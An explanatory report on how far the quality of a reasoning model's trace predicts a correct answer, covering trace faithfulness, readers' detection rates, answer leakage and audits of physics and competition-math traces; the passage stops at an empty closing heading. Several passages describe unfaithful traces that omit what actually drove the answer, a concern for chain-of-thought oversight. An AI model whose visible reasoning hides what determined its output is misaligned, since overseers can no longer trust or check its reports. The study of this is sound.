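# How well the quality of a reasoning trace predicts whether the final answer is correct

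## What a reasoning trace is and what its quality can mean

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out its reasoning at length before it gives a final answer. This written reasoning is called a reasoning trace, or chain of thought. OpenAI's o1 was the first reasoning model, in 2024, and the current models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek all work this way. Models solve multi-step problems, such as those in mathematics and programming, more accurately when they write a trace first. An engineer who cannot check an answer directly may read the trace instead, and trust the answer if the reasoning seems good. But a trace can be good in several senses, and some of them have little to do with whether the answer is correct.

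### From question to trace to answer

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token from all the text so far, and one of the likelier tokens comes next. Reasoning models work the same way. The model receives the question, writes the trace, writes a marker that closes the trace, and then writes the answer. LightLLM's *Reasoning Parser*, a documentation page for software that runs open models, shows the raw output of DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 as a single run of text, with the trace enclosed in a pair of tags and the answer after it. The model therefore computes the answer from text that includes the trace, which is how the trace can help. But it may not help by supplying premises from which the answer follows, as a reader would suppose.

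The training does not guarantee this either. Developers use reinforcement learning, or training by reward, in which they give an ordinary language model many problems with known answers. For each problem, the model writes a trace and a marked-off answer, and a program checks the answer. An algorithm then adjusts the model to make texts ending in correct answers more probable and texts ending in wrong answers less probable. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper critical of how researchers talk about traces, note that the procedure comes "with no guarantees of trace correctness".

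The reason is that the reward does not depend on the trace. Let *x* be the question, *z* the trace, *y* the model's answer and *k* the answer in the key. The reward R(*y*, *k*) is 1 when *y* matches *k* and 0 otherwise. Two traces that lead to the same answer therefore get the same reward, even if one contains a proof and the other a mistake.

Such a reward still favours valid steps indirectly, wherever they make the correct answer more likely. This effect is strong when the answer is a six-digit number, because a trace with a serious mistake will almost never reach the right one. It is weaker when the question offers four options, since a trace that amounts to a blind guess is rewarded a quarter of the time.

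Some developers grade each step of a trace. Kambhampati and colleagues mention methods that use human graders and others that use a model trained for the purpose. Developers also sometimes train models to produce more readable traces. DeepSeek first built a version of its model, R1-Zero, with reinforcement learning alone, and its traces tended to mix English with Chinese. For the released R1, the company added data and filtering to reduce the mixing, which made the traces easier to read but did not ensure that the steps were more accurate.

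Researchers disagree about how much the text of a reasoning trace means. In Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, William Merrill of the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago says that nothing guarantees that a trace is meaningful, while Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI says that the model reasons as a human would. OpenAI likewise says that its models learn through training to try different strategies and recognize their mistakes. The two positions conflict less than they seem to. A model may well learn to test its intermediate results because doing so raises the share of correct answers, but training still doesn't penalize a false step that leaves the answer unchanged.

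### What users see

Anyone who runs an open-weight model, one whose parameters the developer has published, can read the raw trace. DeepSeek's *Thinking Mode* describes a mode, on by default, in which the model outputs a chain of thought before its final answer. OpenAI's open-weight models, the gpt-oss family, write the raw trace to a separate channel named "analysis", according to OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss*. The same page states that the models OpenAI hosts itself will not offer the raw trace for now.

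Users of those hosted models, and of Anthropic's and Google's, get at most a reasoning summary, which is a shortened or rewritten account given in place of the trace. The details below apply to the API, the interface that other people's programs use to call the models.

- OpenAI, in documentation that covers models up to GPT-6.2 Astra, states that it does not expose the raw reasoning tokens. It returns a summary only if the developer asks for one.
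- Google offers "thought summaries" of what its Gemini models write. The developer has to switch them on, and the interface outputs the summary alone.
- Anthropic's *Thinking* is the most explicit: no setting returns the raw chain of thought, and a different model from the one that did the work writes the summary. On recent models, Claude Opus 5.5 among them, the default is to return no reasoning text at all.

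Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full thinking, but Anthropic switched to summaries with the Claude 4 models (AWS, *Differences in thinking across model versions*, 2026).

Summaries vary a good deal in how much they give a reader to check. Anthropic's sample summary, for the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462, contains three divisions with remainder, which anyone can verify, and the result, 21. OpenAI's sample summary, for the capital of France, is a short first-person paragraph about keeping the answer brief.

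Even people who know the field well still confuse reasoning traces with summaries of them. Bubeck told Quanta Magazine that OpenAI had released the chain of thought behind its model's solution of the unit distance problem, a famous open question in mathematics. The magazine pointed out that OpenAI had actually released a "rewritten summary" that two human experts had produced with the help of another OpenAI model. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, propose distinguishing four tiers: the model's internal computation, the raw trace, the processed trace, and the explanation in the interface. Each step away from the computation can lose or distort information. For example, a summary may leave out the hesitations and self-corrections in the original trace.

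### Four meanings of quality

The table gives four invented traces for the problem "How many multiples of 4 are there from 10 to 50?" All four end in the correct answer, which is ten (12 to 48).

| Kind of trace | Working before the answer "10" |
|---|---|
| Valid | The first multiple of 4 in the range is 12, which is 4 × 3. The last is 48, which is 4 × 12. The multipliers run from 3 to 12, and 12 − 3 + 1 = 10. |
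| Plausible but invalid | From 10 to 50 there are 40 whole numbers. Every fourth whole number is a multiple of 4, and 40 ÷ 4 = 10. |
| Valid but unfaithful | The same words as in the valid trace. But the prompt included the remark "I think it's 10", and with "I think it's 11" the model would have answered 11. |
| Valid but hard to follow | 50 by 4, 12. 9 by 4, 2. So 10. |

A trace is **valid** if its steps are true and follow from the question and from earlier steps. Validity depends only on the trace and the question, not on who reads the trace.

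**Plausibility** is how sound a trace looks to a given reader, whether or not it is valid. The plausible but invalid trace contains a false statement, since the range holds 41 whole numbers when both ends are included. The error doesn't change the answer here, but for the range 12 to 48 the same method gives 36 ÷ 4 = 9, when the correct count is still ten. Many readers would accept the trace at a glance, and the correct final answer would make them more likely to do so. Style can also make a trace look sound. Kambhampati and colleagues point out that traces are full of "hmm", "aha" and "wait a minute", as a person's scratch work might be, but that this resemblance is poor evidence that the words serve the same purpose.

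**Faithfulness** is how far the trace reflects what determined the answer. Li and colleagues set a demanding standard: the model's internal activity must represent the step's content and contribute causally to the output. The unfaithful trace in the table has the same wording as the valid one, so a reader cannot tell them apart without changing the remark in the prompt and checking whether the answer changes. This is a practical concern because Anthropic has reported that models very often base their decisions on factors that their visible thinking does not mention.

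However, an unfaithful trace can still contain a valid argument for the answer. The trace here proves that there are ten multiples, even though the model reached its conclusion in another way. A reader who only wants to know whether the answer is 10 can use it, but cannot infer that the model will get the next problem right by the method the trace describes.

**Legibility** is how easily a given reader can follow the trace. The hard-to-follow trace is valid. It counts the twelve multiples of 4 up to 50 and subtracts the two that are no greater than 9. A reader used to counting problems will fill in the missing words at once, but another reader will wonder where the 9 came from. Legibility and plausibility both depend on the reader, but they are different properties. The invalid trace in the table is probably the easiest of the four to read, which is part of why it is persuasive.

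### Four combinations of trace and answer

We call a trace sound if it is valid, and flawed if it contains an error. Either kind can precede a correct or a wrong answer.

A sound trace with a correct answer needs no special explanation, and a flawed trace with a wrong answer usually doesn't either. The flawed trace contains a decisive error, meaning one that the argument for the final answer depends on, as in the method that gives 9 for the range from 12 to 48.

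A flawed trace with a correct answer is a flawed-but-correct trace. Many papers call it a false positive, because a check of the answer alone lets it through. It can come about in several ways:

- The error may be harmless, like the miscount of 40 for 41.
- Two errors may cancel. Suppose the trace runs: the first multiple is 8, the last is 48, and (48 − 8) ÷ 4 = 10. The number 8 lies outside the range, which makes the count one too high. The formula also leaves out the "+ 1" that counting both ends requires, which makes it one too low.
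- The model may reproduce a remembered answer. If the problem and its solution appeared in the training text, the model may write "10" whatever precedes it, even after a working that arrives at 9.
- The model may repair the error. A trace may contain "4 × 13 = 48" and, a line later, the correction to 4 × 12. The slip is real, but nothing rests on it. Whether a study counts such a trace as flawed is a decision for its authors, and the decision can shift the reported numbers a great deal.

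The remaining combination is a sound trace with a wrong answer. If every step is true and follows from what came before, the conclusion is true, so the error must lie outside the steps. The model may reach 10 in the trace and then write 12 as its answer. Or the answer key may be wrong. If the key has 11, a grader will fail a faultless solution that ends in 10 and pass a flawed one that happens to end in 11. If the same key is used in training, R(*y*, *k*) will reward the flawed solution.

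A trace that misreads the question is harder to classify. Suppose the model uses the wrong range, counts the multiples of 4 from 10 to 40, and correctly finds eight. Every line is true of that range and follows from the one before. The trace is still invalid under the strict definition, because it does not follow from the question the user asked. But someone who checks each line only against the one before it will record a sound trace with a wrong answer.

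A sound trace can end in a wrong answer only through a few kinds of accident, while a flawed trace can reach a correct answer in many ways. We would therefore expect a sound trace to be strong evidence that the answer is right, and a flawed trace to be weaker evidence that it is wrong. How much weaker has to be measured, and it will differ between a four-option question and a six-digit sum.

### Actual and perceived quality

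That expectation concerns traces that are in fact sound, but readers can only judge whether a trace is sound, and they can be wrong even under favourable conditions. Li and colleagues describe a case from computer security in which a reasoning model examined C code, where a null character marks the end of a string. The model wrote that null characters inside a string would make the length-measuring function return too small a number, so that the copying functions would overrun the memory set aside. This analysis is wrong, though it resembles a familiar kind of vulnerability, because the measuring and copying functions all stop at the same null character. For a string of measured length *n*, the program had reserved 2*n* + 1 bytes, enough for two copies and the closing null (unless the calculation of the size itself overflows). A jury of three OpenAI models, given the code, the trace and a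 reference answer, unanimously accepted the analysis, but a human audit and an independent expert both rejected it.

There are therefore two questions, which need different evidence. The first is whether a sound trace predicts a correct answer. To study it, someone competent has to check whether each trace's steps hold, preferably without being swayed by the answer. The second is whether a trace that looks sound to its reader predicts a correct answer, which depends on whether the reader is, for example, a specialist, a hurried customer or another model. Someone who relies on a trace needs both the link from soundness to correctness and the link from appearance to soundness. The jury erred on the link from appearance to soundness, so no finding about the link from soundness to correctness would have prevented the error.

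## How to measure whether a trace predicts its answer

A valid trace always leads to a correct answer, unless the model miscopies its result or the answer key is wrong, but an invalid trace can also lead to a correct answer.

In a study, however, "sound" means only that the trace passed some check, and checks can miss errors. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) trained small language models on computer-generated school arithmetic problems and used a program to check each trace. The program verifies that each step uses the right quantities and calculates correctly, but not that it uses the right operation. A trace that adds two numbers it should have multiplied can therefore pass as valid and end in a wrong answer. *TRACE* (2026) presents a looser measure that scores the structure of the argument. Its high-scoring traces with wrong answers include well-structured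 arguments from a false premise and well-structured answers to a misread question, both of which are invalid under the strict definition.

### Three conditional probabilities

Beyond the one case that logic settles, the relationship is a matter of counting. A researcher labels each answer as correct or wrong and, separately, each trace as sound or flawed. Writing P(A | B) for the probability of A given B, there are three numbers to keep apart:

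- **P(correct | sound)** is the share of answers with sound traces that are correct. It matters to someone who has checked a trace and found nothing wrong.
- **P(correct | flawed)** is the share of answers with flawed traces that are correct. It matters to someone who has found an error and wonders whether to discard the answer.
- **P(flawed | correct)** is the share of correct answers that have flawed traces. It matters to someone who marks only the answers and wants to know how much bad reasoning gets through.

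Suppose a hypothetical model answers 1,000 questions and gets 700 right. The traces are flawed for 15% of its correct answers and 95% of its wrong ones.

| | Correct answer | Wrong answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound trace | 595 | 15 | 610 |
| Flawed trace | 105 | 285 | 390 |
| Total | 700 | 300 | 1,000 |

A perfect checker, who recognizes every flawed trace and suspects no sound one, will find that 595 of the 610 answers with sound traces are correct, or 97.5%. Of the 390 answers with flawed traces, 105 are correct, or 27%. (The 15 wrong answers with sound traces stand for copying slips and similar accidents.)

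Three papers could describe the same 1,000 answers in this table and seem to disagree about how far to trust a trace. One could report that sound traces almost always lead to correct answers, another that more than a quarter of flawed traces do too, and a third that about one correct answer in seven has a flawed trace.

Published papers differ in which conditional probability they report. Puduppully and colleagues report P(flawed | correct), which rose from 0.5% to 31.6% as the problems got harder. Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues (2026), in *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive*, report P(correct | flawed) and call it the recovery rate.

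Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, mostly report shares of all test items, which are easy to mistake for conditional probabilities. They trained small models to answer questions about a passage, using short traces that a program could check, and they write that "correct traces led to correct solutions" for only 28% of test problems. This is the share of all problems with both a correct trace and a correct answer, so it can't exceed the share with correct traces. It will be low wherever correct traces are rare, even if most correct traces lead to correct answers.

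Their result for a Llama model on bAbI, a set of simple reading-comprehension questions, shows how much this matters. The model gave a correct answer with a correct trace on 22.6% of items and with an incorrect trace on 71.5%, so about three quarters of its correct answers had incorrect traces. But it answered only about 6% of items wrongly, so even if all of those had correct traces, P(correct | sound) would still be 79%.

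### A reader who makes mistakes

Real readers make mistakes when they check traces. Suppose a reader notices 60% of the flawed traces and wrongly suspects 30% of the sound ones. Of the 700 correct answers, the reader will accept 70% of the 595 with sound traces and 40% of the 105 with flawed ones, for an average total of 458.5. The other cells can be calculated the same way.

| | Correct answer | Wrong answer | Total |
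|---|---|---|---|
| Trace looks sound | 458.5 | 124.5 | 583 |
| Trace looks flawed | 241.5 | 175.5 | 417 |

The answer is correct 79% of the time when the trace looks sound to this reader and 58% of the time when it looks flawed. The traces, and the link between soundness and correctness, are the same as for the perfect checker, so the reader's mistakes alone shrink the gap from 71 percentage points to 21.

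This calculation assumes that the reader notices 60% of flawed traces whether their answers are correct or not. That may well be false, since an error that makes the answer wrong is often larger than one that doesn't. If the reader instead notices 70% of the flawed traces with wrong answers and a third of those with correct answers, the overall detection rate is still 60%. But answers whose traces look sound are then correct 84% of the time, and those whose traces look flawed are correct 51% of the time. The overall detection rate therefore does not by itself determine how well the reader's verdicts predict whether answers are correct.

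The base rate, the share of answers that are correct before anyone looks at the trace, matters even more. Let *b* be the base rate, *h* the share of correct answers that the reader accepts and *f* the share of wrong answers that the reader accepts. Then

P(correct | accepted) = *bh* / (*bh* + (1 − *b*)*f*).

The formula is simpler in odds. Acceptance multiplies the odds that the answer is correct, *b*/(1 − *b*), by *h*/*f*. This factor is 0.85/0.05 = 17 for the perfect checker and 0.655/0.415, or about 1.6, for the fallible reader.

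If the model is instead right 95% of the time and everything else stays the same, 99.7% of the answers whose traces the perfect checker judges sound are correct, as are 75% of those whose traces it judges flawed. With the fallible reader, these figures are 97% and 92%. An answer whose trace looks flawed to this reader is therefore still very probably right. Out of every thousand answers, a reader who discards all those with flawed-looking traces will lose 328 correct ones to avoid 29 wrong ones.

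Keeping everything else the same is a simplification, however. A model that is right more often has usually been given easier questions, where fewer of its correct answers may have flawed traces, as Puduppully and colleagues found.

### Lift, balanced accuracy, AUC and d′

**Lift** is accuracy when a feature is present in the trace minus accuracy when it is absent. Nyandwi and colleagues use it for features such as self-correction, but the feature can also be soundness, or looking sound to a given reader. In the example, soundness has a lift of 97.5 − 26.9, or about 71 points, and looking sound has a lift of 21 points. Lift is easy to understand, but it depends on the base rate. When the model is right 95% of the time, these lifts fall to 25 and 5 points, even though neither the reader nor the traces got worse.

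**Balanced accuracy** is the average of the share of flawed traces caught and the share of sound traces passed. For the fallible reader it is (0.60 + 0.70)/2 = 0.65, and it does not change with the base rate. A reader that gives every trace the same verdict scores 0.5, which is chance. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026) tested how well eight language models found errors in physics solutions. A DeepSeek model caught 97% of the flawed traces, which would rank it first by errors caught, but it passed only 8% of the sound ones, so its balanced accuracy was 0.525.

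**AUC** is the chance that a score ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting as half. If flawed traces are the positive cases and the reader answers only yes or no, AUC equals balanced accuracy, 0.65. A graded score can have a higher AUC. Suppose the reader calls 40% of flawed traces "clearly wrong" and another 20% "doubtful", but calls only 5% of sound traces "clearly wrong" and 25% "doubtful". The reader still suspects 60% of flawed traces and 30% of sound ones, but AUC rises to 0.70 because the "clearly wrong" ratings go mostly to flawed traces.

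An AUC is hard to interpret without knowing which cases count as positive. The yes-or-no reader's AUC is 0.62 when the positive cases are correct answers instead of flawed traces. A paper on finding errors and a paper on predicting whether answers are correct could therefore report different AUCs for the same verdicts.

**Discrimination** is a reader's ability to accept correct answers more often than wrong ones, as distinct from a general readiness to accept. Psychologists measure it with d′ ("d-prime"):

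d′ = *z*(*h*) − *z*(*f*),

where *z* turns a proportion into a position on the bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle. The fallible reader accepts 65.5% of correct answers and 41.5% of wrong ones, so d′ = 0.40 − (−0.21) = 0.61. A reader who cannot tell them apart has a d′ of zero. Compare a much more trusting reader, who accepts 92% of correct answers and 78% of wrong ones. This reader's d′ is also about 0.6. The two differ in how much they let through, but hardly at all in how well they tell right from wrong (on the usual assumption that the evidence for correct and wrong answers follows two bell curves of equal width).

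In the results table, AUC and d′ measure how well yes-or-no verdicts predict correct answers, while balanced accuracy measures how well flawed traces are detected.

| Measure | Perfect checker, base rate 70% | Fallible reader, 70% | Perfect checker, 95% | Fallible reader, 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct when trace passes | 97.5% | 79% | 99.7% | 97% |
| Correct when trace fails | 27% | 58% | 75% | 92% |
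| Lift, in points | 71 | 21 | 25 | 5 |
| Balanced accuracy | 1.00 | 0.65 | 1.00 | 0.65 |
| AUC | 0.90 | 0.62 | 0.90 | 0.62 |
| d′ | 2.7 | 0.61 | 2.7 | 0.61 |

### Question difficulty

All of these measures can mislead when a question's difficulty affects both the trace and the answer. For example, a model might be right on 95% of 500 easy questions and 45% of 500 hard ones, and its traces might express doubt on 10% of the easy questions and 70% of the hard ones. If doubt is unrelated to correctness within each group, then across all 1,000 questions, answers with doubtful traces are correct 51% of the time and the others 82.5% of the time. Doubt then has a lift of −31 points, which comes entirely from the mix of questions.

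Whether this is a distortion depends on how the figure is used. A user who doesn't know how hard a question is can still treat doubt in the trace as a warning. But the pooled figure is the wrong measure for someone who wants to know whether the trace adds anything to what they could predict from the question alone, or which of two answers to the same question to prefer.

Question difficulty can confound the relationship between trace length and correctness. *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (2025) reports that harder questions need longer traces, but that among several answers to the same question, the correct ones tend to be shorter. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) also identifies the question as a confounding factor, so it groups questions and computes correlations within each group. Pooling questions can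 also hide a relationship. In *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (2025), Claude 3.7 showed no significant correlation across all of GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, but did show one among the questions that people had labelled "Hard Graduate".

The questions people label as hard may not be the ones a model gets wrong. *Between Underthinking and Overthinking* (2025) therefore defines difficulty by the model's results. The model answers each question ten times, and the question counts as easy if all ten answers are correct, hard if none is, and medium otherwise. Only medium questions allow a comparison between correct and wrong answers to the same question, because the others don't have both.

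Nyandwi and colleagues compared traces for the same question, using eight traces from a small Qwen model for each of 250 mathematics problems. Across all their language models and benchmarks, traces that expressed uncertainty had a lift of −14 points. Within single questions, the lift was +1 point for the reasoning version of the Qwen model and −9 for the ordinary version. The narrower choice of model and problems may explain some of this change, but we would also expect it if doubt were largely a sign of a hard question.

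Even comparing traces within one question has limits, as Nyandwi and colleagues acknowledge. A trace that happens to start with a good approach may both sound confident and end correctly, without the confidence contributing to the correct answer.

Difficulty also affects the margin of error. Several traces for one question share its difficulty, so they carry less information than the same number of traces for different questions. Yeadon and colleagues had 237 traces for 79 questions. To compute their intervals, they drew 79 questions at random with replacement, took all the traces of each question drawn, recalculated the result, and repeated this 2,000 times. Drawing individual traces instead would have made the intervals too narrow.

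### Answer leakage

Answer leakage is the distortion that arises when a rater already knows whether a trace's answer is correct. If the fallible reader has the answer key and reverses half of the verdicts that conflict with it, the lift of looking sound rises from 21 to 57 points, although the reader is no better at following an argument. Balanced accuracy also rises, from 0.65 to 0.75, because most flawed traces end in wrong answers. But the reader identifies only 30% of the flawed traces with correct answers as flawed, down from 60%.

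Nobody even has to read the traces to get a good score this way. In the example, a rule that flags a trace whenever its answer differs from the key has a balanced accuracy of 0.85. Yeadon and colleagues calculated that the same rule would score 0.89 on their physics traces while missing every flawed-but-correct one. (They also changed the supplied answer while leaving the trace alone, and the models' verdicts changed with it.)

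Leakage is a concern for some of the largest correlations. Nyandwi and colleagues used GPT-4o to label features of traces, and gave it the correct answer along with the model's output. One label recorded whether the expressed confidence matched the strength of the reasoning. Among the language-only models, answers were correct 99.6% of the time when GPT-4o applied this label and 20% of the time when it didn't, a lift of about 80 points. This lift is larger than a perfect checker achieves in the invented example, and it may partly reflect GPT-4o's knowledge of the correct answer.

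Nyandwi and colleagues give a reason to doubt that the judge merely copied the answer's correctness. If it had, the label should have been common on lucky guesses, where the answer is correct but the reasoning is not, and it was rare there. This is a fair point, but the same judge, using the same answer key, also decided which traces were lucky guesses.

Leakage can also affect the experts who set the reference labels. Yeadon and colleagues note that they set their labels with the reference answers in view, which could make subtle errors easier to miss when the answer was correct. If experts missed a third of the 105 flawed-but-correct traces in the example, their labels would give a P(flawed | correct) of 10% instead of 15%, and a P(correct | flawed) of 20% instead of 27%. P(correct | sound) would barely change.

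Withholding the answer key until the rater has judged the trace reduces the influence of the answer's correctness on that judgment, but cannot eliminate it. The trace ends in a conclusion, and a rater competent enough to judge the steps may also know the correct answer.

### What counts as an error

Yeadon and colleagues asked for the earliest false statement in each trace, even if the trace later corrected it or never used it. Their rules did not count dropping an approach or leaving out a proof as an error, but they did count a false claim made while trying an approach that was later dropped. They preferred the earliest false statement to the error that determined the answer, because identifying that error would have required a further, less reliable judgement.

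Puduppully and colleagues are stricter in another respect. Their program rejects a step that uses the wrong quantity even if that quantity has the same value as the right one, and so every number written is correct.

Under strict rules, graders mark many errors that make no difference to the answer. Yeadon and colleagues identified 24 flawed traces with correct answers, and only 2 of them had a decisive error. Suppose that in the invented example, 15 of the 105 flawed traces with correct answers contain a decisive error, as do all 285 flawed traces with wrong answers. If only decisive errors count, P(flawed | correct) falls from 15% to 2%, and P(correct | flawed) falls from 27% to 5%. This change in counting makes a flawed trace look like a much stronger sign of a wrong answer, even though the model is the same.

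*Reasoning Jury* (2026) reports both kinds of count for the same traces. A jury of language models marked the defects in one model's solutions to competition mathematics problems. It found an average of 0.99 defects per trace when the answer was correct and 4.86 when it was wrong, about five times as many. For defects that the jury classed as fatal, the averages were 0.17 and 2.31, about fourteen times as many. (An average of 0.99 doesn't mean that 99% of the correct answers had a flawed trace, because a few traces with many defects could produce it.)

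The narrower definition is closer to what most readers care about, but it can lead to circular reasoning. If a grader calls an error decisive because the answer was wrong, decisive errors are guaranteed to predict wrong answers. To avoid this, the grader has to decide from the argument alone whether the conclusion depends on the faulty step.

### When a study finds no relationship

Bhambri and colleagues used a chi-square test to check whether trace correctness and answer correctness were independent in two of their models. The test compares the counts in the four cells with the counts expected if the two were unrelated. A value above 3.841 would arise by chance less than 5% of the time. They obtained 0.34 and 2.93, and concluded that "the null hypothesis is correct".

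A chi-square value below the threshold does not show independence. It means only that the data are compatible with independence, and they may be just as compatible with a strong relationship. For example, with 50 answers in the same proportions as the fallible reader's table, the lift is still 21 points, but chi-square is 2.5, so the test fails to reject independence. The 95% confidence interval for the lift runs from about −5 to +47 points. Bhambri and colleagues also tested only models that they had deliberately trained on incorrect traces, so their result is weak evidence about models trained in the usual way.

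Yeadon and colleagues interpret a similar result more carefully. Traces with flawed reasoning but correct answers had a median of 10 steps, while traces with wrong answers had a median of 12.5. The difference was not statistically significant, and they concluded only that a very large difference in length was unlikely.

To show that trace and answer are nearly independent, a study needs a narrow interval around zero for the lift. Estimating the lift to within 2 points either way would take more than 8,000 answers, each to a different question, if the base rate is 70% and the reader accepts traces as often as the reader in the example does.

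## Audits of traces in mathematics and physics

In 2022, before there were reasoning models, the Google team that built Minerva, a language model for mathematics and science, checked by hand some of its solutions to MATH, a set of school competition problems. They estimated that about 8% of the solutions with correct answers had faulty reasoning, and that the share was higher on the hardest problems. Later audits used harder questions and mostly found higher shares, between 16% and 38%, but they differ a good deal in what they count as a flaw.

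### A physics corpus with every trace labelled

Yeadon and colleagues carried out the most careful audit of recent models, and the previous section used their 237 physics traces as an example. They took their questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of 2,500 very hard questions. They kept physics questions that needed several steps of reasoning and asked for an exact answer rather than a multiple-choice one, which makes a lucky guess less likely. They dropped questions that were ill-posed or had more than one defensible answer, which left 79.

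Of the 99 questions examined closely, 16 had reference answers that were incorrect or made no physical sense. The final set of 79 questions includes 14 with corrected reference answers.

GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each answered every question once, in numbered steps that ended with a boxed answer. The audit covered these solutions, written on request, but not any hidden reasoning that came before them, which may have contained false starts.

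Physicists and two language models then looked separately for the first false step in each trace. The physicists read 174 of the 237 traces. Claude Opus 4.8 labelled all 237, GPT-5.5 argued against its labels, and Claude gave a final verdict after seeing the exchange and a set of labels that GPT-5.5 had produced on its own. The lead author combined the physicists' and the models' labels and settled disagreements without knowing which group had proposed which label. The table shows how often the two groups agreed, along with results from an earlier trial in which six annotators read the same 18 traces.

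| Question | Agreement between annotators in the trial | Agreement between physicists and models |
|---|---|---|
| Is the final answer correct? | 93% | 96% |
| Does the trace contain an error? | 86% | 79% |
| Which step is the first error? | 43% | 51% |

Choosing steps at random would have given about 15% agreement on the last question in the main study. The two groups rarely disagreed about an answer, but they disagreed about whether the reasoning contained an error in one trace in five. The lead author decided the final label for 42 traces, including 16 of the 24 that combined a correct answer with an error, so the smallest category depended most on one person's judgement.

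These are the final counts:

| | Correct answer | Wrong answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound trace | 130 | 0 | 130 |
| Flawed trace | 24 | 83 | 107 |
| Total | 154 | 83 | 237 |

All 130 answers with sound traces were correct, so P(correct | sound) is 100%. P(correct | flawed) is 24/107, or 22%, so the lift of soundness is 78 percentage points. P(flawed | correct) is 24/154, or 16%. With so few traces, the margins are wide. Even if every trace came from a different question, the 95% interval would run from about 16% to 31% for P(correct | flawed) and from 11% to 22% for P(flawed | correct).

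### How much the definition guarantees

The 100% figure is much less informative than it looks. Yeadon and colleagues call a trace flawed if any numbered step asserts something false, and the last numbered step states the answer, so a trace with a wrong answer is flawed by definition. The labelling rules did allow for a wrong answer with no clearly locatable error, and the annotators put no trace in that category. But they had the reference answers, so they knew which traces contained an error.

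A reader without the key will miss some of these errors, so the answers that such a reader accepts will not all be correct.

The 22% is a real finding, since nothing in the definition forces a flawed trace to end correctly or wrongly. It does depend on how serious a flaw has to be. Yeadon and colleagues sorted the 24 errors behind correct answers by the part they played in the argument:

- **Repaired or exploratory (8 traces).** In a problem about quantum channels, the model claimed that a certain quantity, the Choi rank, was one. Several steps later it calculated the rank properly and went on from the right value.
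- **Supplementary (7 traces).** In a problem about a wave passing through a slab, the model described the phase of the transmitted wave wrongly, but the question asked only for the amplitude.
- **Numerical or algebraic, with no effect on the result (7 traces).** One derivation used the wrong factor in two places, and the two extra factors multiplied to one.
- **Decisive (2 traces).** The argument for the answer failed, and the answer was correct anyway.

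In the two decisive cases, the model reached a correct answer through a bad argument. One question asked how a mute on a violin's bridge changes the parameters of a model of the instrument, including whether a particular resonance frequency goes up or down. The model answered "down" because an amplitude falls, which is the wrong quantity. The frequency also falls, but because the mute adds mass. The other question asked how many eigenvalues of a certain kind lie below 14. The model argued that the non-zero eigenvalues come in exactly equal pairs, which is false, because the two values in question are about 11.79 and 11.85. Both are below 14, so the count was right. Both questions asked for something coarse, a direction or a small whole number, which a bad argument can still get right.

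If only decisive errors count as flaws, and every trace with a wrong answer contains one, the share of flawed traces that reach a correct answer drops from 22% to about 2% (2 of 85), and the share of correct answers with flawed traces drops from 16% to about 1%. Most of the traces in this corpus that have any flaw but reach a correct answer would therefore not mislead anyone about the answer or why it is true.

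### A jury on competition mathematics

Raw traces are far longer than the tidy physics solutions. *Reasoning Jury* examined 1,920 of them, averaging about 13,000 tokens. They came from Nemotron 3 Super, an open-weight model from Nvidia, which attempted each of the 30 problems of AIME 2026 64 times. (AIME is an American competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999.) Four other open-weight models made up the jury. They received the problem, the trace and the model's final response, but their instructions did not include the answer key.

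The paper's counts are enough to build a table like the one for physics. In this table, a trace fails if the jury found any defect other than a difference of style.

| | Correct answer | Wrong answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defect found | 1,031 | 12 | 1,043 |
| At least one defect | 505 | 372 | 877 |
| Total | 1,536 | 384 | 1,920 |

An answer was correct 98.8% of the time when the jury found no defect in its trace and 57.6% of the time when it found one. The jury found defects in the traces of 32.9% of the correct answers. Because the jury didn't have the answer key, the 98.8% is more informative than the 100% in physics, but it may still partly reflect the jurors' ability to solve the problems themselves.

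Nemotron's flagged traces ended in a correct answer 58% of the time, compared with 22% for flawed traces in physics. About half of this gap is due to Nemotron's higher overall accuracy, which was 80%, compared with 65% for the physics models. If Nemotron's accuracy had been 65% and the jury had still flagged the same shares of correct and wrong answers, 39% of flagged traces would have ended correctly.

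The rest probably comes from the jury's strictness and its mistakes. Under its instructions, small imprecisions such as rounding differences count as minor defects. Nobody checked its verdicts on these traces against human labels. On a set of olympiad solutions whose faulty steps people had marked, similar juries of open-weight models were right about 80% of the steps they flagged. If the AIME jury was about as accurate, a fair number of the 505 traces may have nothing wrong with them.

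The jurors' instructions define a fatal defect as one that teaches a false general rule, such as a wrong formula. An arithmetic slip is only "major", even if it makes the answer wrong. Since "fatal" does not mean that the defect changed the answer, the finding that fatal defects were about fourteen times as common in traces with wrong answers is not true by definition. However, jurors must also mark every later step that relies on an error with the same severity, so a trace that builds on a false formula for fifty steps can receive many fatal marks for one mistake. This may inflate the contrast, as may the pooling of easy and hard problems.

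There is some evidence that the jury's descriptions of defects contain useful information. Nemotron tried again on all 877 flagged traces, once with only the numbers of the faulty steps and once with the jury's account of what was wrong and how badly. It answered 71.2% correctly with the step numbers and 76.2% with the full account. The full account led it to correct 181 wrong answers, compared with 146 for step numbers alone, and to change 18 correct answers to wrong ones, compared with 27. The improvement over the original accuracy of 57.6% is harder to interpret, because a second attempt can succeed without any help.

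### Wrong answers after plausible working

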